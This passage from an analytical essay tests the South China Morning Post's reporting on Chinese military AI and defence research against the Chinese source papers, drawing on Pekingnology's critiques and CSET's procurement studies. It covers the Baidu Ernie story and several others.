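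According to Horowitz, China displayed the AJX-002, a UUV roughly 18 to 20 metres long, in the September 2025 parade. By that autumn it was also testing two designs of about 40 metres in the South China Sea. Chen's 2018 story was therefore broadly right, since China has built large unmanned submarines. But they may not do what his sources promised. Horowitz says it is unclear whether the capabilities on paper match reality, and nothing in the testimony connects these vehicles with Lin's programme.

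Lin is better supported as a source. CSET's *Leviathan Wakes* names the Shenyang Institute of Automation as one of three state-sponsored institutions central to China's work on autonomous undersea vehicles. Horowitz cites the same study for the institute's Qianlong vehicles, which set Chinese records for depth and endurance. Someone in Lin's post could plausibly have known about a secret submarine programme. That makes Chen's story more credible than one based on an anonymous tip, but does not confirm the 2021 target.

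Testimony that does not cite Chen can still depend on the kind of reporting he does. Horowitz describes a drone-mounted quantum sensor for detecting submarines, which Chinese researchers had presented in the Chinese Journal of Scientific Instrument. In the note, Horowitz cites The Quantum Insider, an English-language technology site. The claim followed a familiar route from a single Chinese paper through a news article to an American policy audience. The testimony gives no evidence that an SCMP story was part of that route.

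Indirect use is also hard to trace. Stokes refers readers to Kania's 2019 testimony for a detailed account of China's military AI research, so checking whether Chen's reporting entered Stokes's work that way would mean going through the testimony's notes as well. A claim similar to one of Chen's is not enough to establish a link. The same caution applies to the AI incident monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, which compiles its entries from news coverage. Its August 2026 entry on robotic island defences has no confirmed connection with Chen, and one should not be assumed just because he often writes about such things.

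## What the Chinese papers say when they are checked

The surest way to check an SCMP story is to read it beside the Chinese paper. Zichen Wang's newsletter, Pekingnology, did this for ten of the newspaper's science stories, one in January 2024 and nine in spring 2025. Wang is a former reporter for Xinhua, China's state news agency, and later joined the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing. Readers may suspect someone with that background of wanting to protect China's image. Wang wrote in 2025 that nobody had prompted or paid him to write the review, but a better reason to take him seriously is that he printed passages from the papers in Chinese, so anyone who reads Chinese can check his translations.

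Wang named no reporters, so his cases are evidence about the SCMP's coverage of Chinese science, not about Chen in particular. He also picked stories he thought were bad, so they cannot show how often the newspaper misreports a paper.

### The Baidu article

On 12 January 2024, the South China Morning Post reported in *China's military lab AI connects to commercial large language models* that a PLA laboratory had "forged a physical link" between its own AI and two commercial models, Baidu's Ernie and iFlyTek's Spark. The military AI supposedly turned sensor data and frontline reports into text or images, sent them to the commercial models and wrote its own follow-up prompts, with no human involved. The article said that in a simulation of a US invasion of Libya in 2011, the models had "successfully predicted" what American forces would do next.

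Sun Yifeng and colleagues at the PLA's Information Engineering University wrote the source paper for the journal *Command Control & Simulation*. In Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu*, Wang translated the abstract and conclusion and found a proposal for software that did not yet exist. The researchers called it a "situation awareness agent" that would learn from simulated battles and forecast how a real one might develop, leaving the final decision to humans. They sketched components for memory, planning, execution and evaluation, and described the work as "a preliminary idea and attempt".

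The paper did describe experiments with LLMs, which consisted of three prompts and three answers. First the researchers gave Ernie a list of Libyan and American forces and of likely targets, including Muammar Gaddafi's compound in Tripoli, and asked how the Americans would organise their aircraft. Then they asked how Libya should respond if it learned of the American deployment. Ernie's answer was general advice, such as concentrating air defence missiles around Tripoli and Benghazi. Finally they gave Spark a map of the 1991 Gulf War and asked where several American and Arab units would go next. Spark's one-sentence answer sent some towards Basra and the others towards Hafar al-Batin.

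The SCMP identified the wrong Libyan conflict. The F-111F bombers in the prompt had left American service well before 2011, and the forces and targets fit the US air strikes of 1986. The prediction was also less impressive than it sounds, because the prompt gave Ernie the overall plan, telling it to assume that the Americans would first destroy Libya's air defences and then attack the main targets. The researchers asked for a reconnaissance route, but the part of the answer they printed only allocated aircraft. Wang's colleague Yuxuan Jia pointed out that Ernie might have learned about the raid from its training data. Sun's team themselves judged Ernie's answers too general.

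The SCMP reported that the military AI had created the map. The researchers had written that it came from a classic battle, and Wang found maps with the same arrows and symbols in open sources.

The claim that no human was involved seems to come from one Chinese word, *quanzidong*, which ordinarily means "fully automatic". Wang calls the SCMP's version a mistranslation and suggests "of its own volition", which is hardly better. The newspaper's real mistake was to miss that the word described what the researchers hoped machines would do, when they had actually just put questions to a chatbot.

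Some of this confusion comes from the paper itself. In one passage, an "agent" describes the battlefield to Ernie, as if the program already existed, and only the next paragraph suggests that the researchers wrote the prompt. Wang's flat statement that "there wasn't a military AI" also goes a little too far. The same team had published papers on software agents for war games, so it may well have had a system of some kind, though the paper does not show one communicating with Ernie.

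### What the SCMP corrected

Baidu's American shares fell 7 per cent on the day the article appeared, according to Xu's *Baidu's ChatGPT-Like Ernie Bot Is Not Linked to Chinese Army* (2024). The company told the newspaper on Saturday that it had no affiliation with the university. On Monday 15 January its Hong Kong shares fell 11.5 per cent, their largest fall since 2022 according to TechNode's *Baidu denies report of partnership with Chinese military organizations* (2024). Pekingnology put the loss at HK$36 billion. AP's *Tech firm Baidu denies report that its Ernie AI chatbot is linked* (2024) connected the drop to investors' fears that Washington might sanction Chinese technology firms with military links, as it had done with Huawei.

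Wang's two posts give different days for when the SCMP withdrew the "physical link". The first says the newspaper flagged the change at 6:04 pm on Monday, while the second, written more than a year later, puts the correction on Tuesday afternoon. Monday is correct, because Baidu (2024) issued a statement at 7:49 pm Hong Kong time that day noting that the newspaper had already corrected its report. Baidu filed the same text with the Hong Kong stock exchange as *Response to Media Reports* (2024). The second post also places Wang's rebuttal before the correction, which makes it look as if he had forced the newspaper to make it. His first post already mentions the correction, so the rebuttal presumably came afterwards.

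The SCMP made a narrow correction, adding a note that the laboratory had "tested its system on the Baidu model" and that there was "no dedicated line between the two". The amended article still describes a military AI that writes its own prompts, dates the Libyan scenario to 2011 and refers to "the link between the two systems", but it also includes Baidu's denial and the researchers' statement that the work was preliminary. Wang reports no reply from the newspaper to his other criticisms. He does mention that it corrected another story, an August 2024 report on underwater communication, by removing Huawei's name from the headline and opening.

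Even critics of the Baidu story repeated its mistakes. *Baidu strongly denies rumor of link between its AI tool and China’s* (Global Times, 2024) quoted experts who blamed Western media for the damage to Baidu, and repeated the SCMP's incorrect date of 2011, although Global Times reporters could presumably read the Chinese paper. Two days after the correction, *US “will probably sanction” Baidu despite Chinese military AI denials* (Blair, 2024) reported that analysts still expected American sanctions.

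The claim then reached the US military's own academics. In July 2024, two researchers at the Air Force Institute of Technology stated as fact that China "employs" Ernie to predict human behaviour on the battlefield (Caballero and Jenkins, 2024, *On Large Language Models in National Security Applications*). They cited an Interesting Engineering article that closely followed the SCMP's, judging by the summary in iHLS's *China’s New AI Model Predicts Movements on the Battlefield*. The sentence is a small part of a long survey, and the researchers were giving their own views, not the Air Force's. But they described a proposal with three chatbot prompts as a system in use, and they had had six months to find the correction.

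The SCMP was right that Chinese military researchers were interested in commercial models. Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes*, a study of generative AI in Chinese military intelligence, concluded that the PLA and China's defence industry had "very likely" adapted foreign and domestic LLMs for intelligence tasks. But Reuters' *Chinese military researchers use US AI models to develop defence systems* describes one method that is nearly the opposite of a physical link. Researchers in a PLA cyber unit wrote that they could not use commercial models directly on classified information because of security concerns. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code, then used the summaries to train a Chinese model that could run inside military networks.

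### A chip and a water cannon

In April 2024 the SCMP reported that Chinese researchers had installed a Jetson TX2i, a cheap Nvidia computer module, in a hypersonic aircraft that could fly faster than Mach 7. The abstract that Pekingnology reprinted does not mention an aircraft. The researchers had a simplified mathematical model of a scramjet, the type of engine such an aircraft uses, and wanted it to run fast enough to help control the engine in flight. They rewrote it so that a graphics processor could do many of the calculations at once, and tested it on an embedded controller. The model ran more than 6.7 times faster, and no run took longer than 25 milliseconds.

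The SCMP reported that calculations that used to take "seconds" now took 25 milliseconds. If a 6.7-fold speedup brought the time down to 25 milliseconds, the calculations previously took about a sixth of a second, though the figures may come from different tests. In its 17th paragraph, the SCMP reported the researchers' warning that they had modelled only the combustion chamber and would need to add the air intake, among other things, before applying the work to a hypersonic vehicle. The SCMP also called the module an AI chip, but the team used it for fluid dynamics, and nothing in the abstract suggests that the model used AI.

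The AI label is easier to defend in a story from the same month, about an "AI-controlled" water cannon. Wang asks sarcastically whether a camera and an algorithm now count as AI. The label is generous but defensible, because the abstract mentions back propagation, the standard method of training neural networks. The SCMP did not invent the use at sea either, since the abstract begins with the problem of marine police whose water jets miss when their ships roll.

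The newspaper did exaggerate how far development had got. The researchers had built a system to steady the jet, with motion sensors to correct for the ship's movement and a camera to see where the water landed. It reduced the aiming error by more than 33 per cent. According to Pekingnology, they tested it at what looks like a small river, with the cannon fixed to the ground. The SCMP claimed in its subheading that the error would be only two metres "in rough conditions", and in its headline that the weapon would "change the game in South China Sea". A test on land is weak evidence for either claim.

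The SCMP also added an American target in several of Wang's other cases, which do not involve AI. One story described a threat to the F-22 stealth fighter from a radar method that uses Starlink satellite signals. The paper was about detecting small, slow drones. In its simulation, a drone flying at 100 metres had to pass within about 77 metres horizontally of the line between satellite and receiver to be detected.

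SCMP science stories can be open about how early the work is. Chen wrote in the second sentence of *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander* that the system was "strictly confined to a laboratory", where it led forces in computer war games. The headline made a large claim, but the word "cage" hinted at this limit.

### The cable cutter

Wang's longest case in 2025 has nothing to do with AI, but it reached think tanks in Europe and Australia. In March the SCMP reported that China had "unveiled" a device that could cut armoured seabed cables at depths of up to 4,000 metres and might "reset the world order". The source was a February paper by engineers at the China Ship Scientific Research Centre, who had cut a cable 60 millimetres thick in a water tank. The SCMP described the crushing pressure at 4,000 metres and the parts designed to withstand it, which could easily leave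 readers thinking that the cutter had worked at that depth.

Wang makes mistakes of his own. To show how small the device was, he gives its weight as 5.14 kilograms and the capacity of its "fuel tank" as 450 millilitres. The Chinese text he quotes gives 5.14 kilograms as the weight in water, which is less than the weight on land, and the 450 millilitres is the volume of oil inside the housing. The cutter is electric and needs no fuel tank. The oil is probably there to balance the water pressure, which would mean the engineers designed the device for deep water even though they tested it in a tank.

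The SCMP called the paper "peer-reviewed", but Wang doubts that other specialists assessed it with much care before publication. The journal, *Mechanical Engineer*, promises authors a decision within five working days and charges them a fee, which one anonymous author put at 3,000 yuan (about $413). Another complained that the journal was no longer "core", a common mark of quality in China. The five-day promise is stronger evidence for Wang's doubt than the fee, since many respectable journals charge one, and the anonymous complaints are the weakest evidence.

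Journal quality matters less than Wang implies, though. A strict reviewer might have demanded the full prompts from Sun's team, or a clearer account of the tank test from the cable engineers, but neither paper would have become evidence of a working weapon. An outside engineer could have told the SCMP this before it ran the stories. The newspaper does consult specialists for some of its military AI coverage. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University's CSET, gave his views for one such article, according to the centre's *The AI race* (2026).

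According to Pekingnology, the cable story misled Bloomberg, CNN, the Berlin think tank MERICS and the Lowy Institute in Sydney. Wang quotes nothing from MERICS, so his post does not show how heavily MERICS relied on the claim. He quotes a Lowy scholar who thought that "the very public unveiling of such a device" pointed more to "strategic communication" than to technological innovation. But the publicity came from the SCMP, as it did with Meng Hao's study, and it came a month after the engineers' paper appeared in a minor Chinese journal.

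### Studies built on many records

CSET's researchers collect Chinese records in bulk to avoid depending on any single paper. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI, published from 2020 to 2022, and concentrated on 59 that discussed obstacles. The Chinese writers generally saw AI as a chance to catch up with the United States, but many feared that the PLA was still behind. They worried about poor data, inadequate sensors and testing, communications that might fail in a war, and AI that soldiers could not trust. SCMP headlines reflect little of this doubt. Bresnick does not claim that the doubts are correct, because the writers may not know what the PLA has and may censor themselves.

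McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, looked at purchases instead, analysing 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence groups and research institutes with long-standing military ties were still the leading suppliers. But of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts, almost three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership. The 2,090 notices that gave a price added up to $535.5 million, a tiny part of China's military spending, though secret contracts would raise the total.

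Large studies need checking too. McFaul and colleagues report that the number of awards rose 16 per cent between the last eight months of 2023 and the same period of 2024, but their own counts, 1,039 and 1,249, show a rise of 20 per cent.

The third study, *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), draws on more than 9,000 PLA requests for proposals from the same two years. Most had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, and the researchers found none for a major weapons system. They read this as a sign of experiments and prototypes. Many requests sought ways to detect American ships and submarines. Meng Hao's submarine study therefore addressed a problem that the PLA wants to solve, but the requests do not support its 5 per cent figure.

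These studies are broad but reveal little about any particular machine. A request shows what the PLA wants and an award shows which supplier it chose, but neither shows whether the product works. A technical paper can describe the design and the test. For example, Pomfret and Pang (2024) of Reuters, citing a June 2024 paper, reported that six Chinese researchers from three institutions, two of them under the PLA's Academy of Military Science, had built ChatBIT, a military question-answering tool, on Meta's Llama 2 13B model. A count of contracts would probably not have revealed which American model the researchers used.

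Reuters also asked Meta for a response, and the company called the use unauthorised. OODA Loop's account of the story, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, noted that the researchers had not said how they measured ChatBIT's performance or whether it was in service. The SCMP failed to leave that question open in its reporting on Ernie.

Outsiders can also check a single paper. Wang could criticize the Baidu story in detail because he could read what Sun's team had written. CSET's readers cannot do the same with the procurement requests, which are no longer online. Probasco and colleagues withheld references to individual documents because the documents are sensitive, though they invite readers to contact them about sources. They explain how they selected the requests, and they compared the machine translations with the Chinese originals, but readers have to rely on their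 account of what any one request contained.
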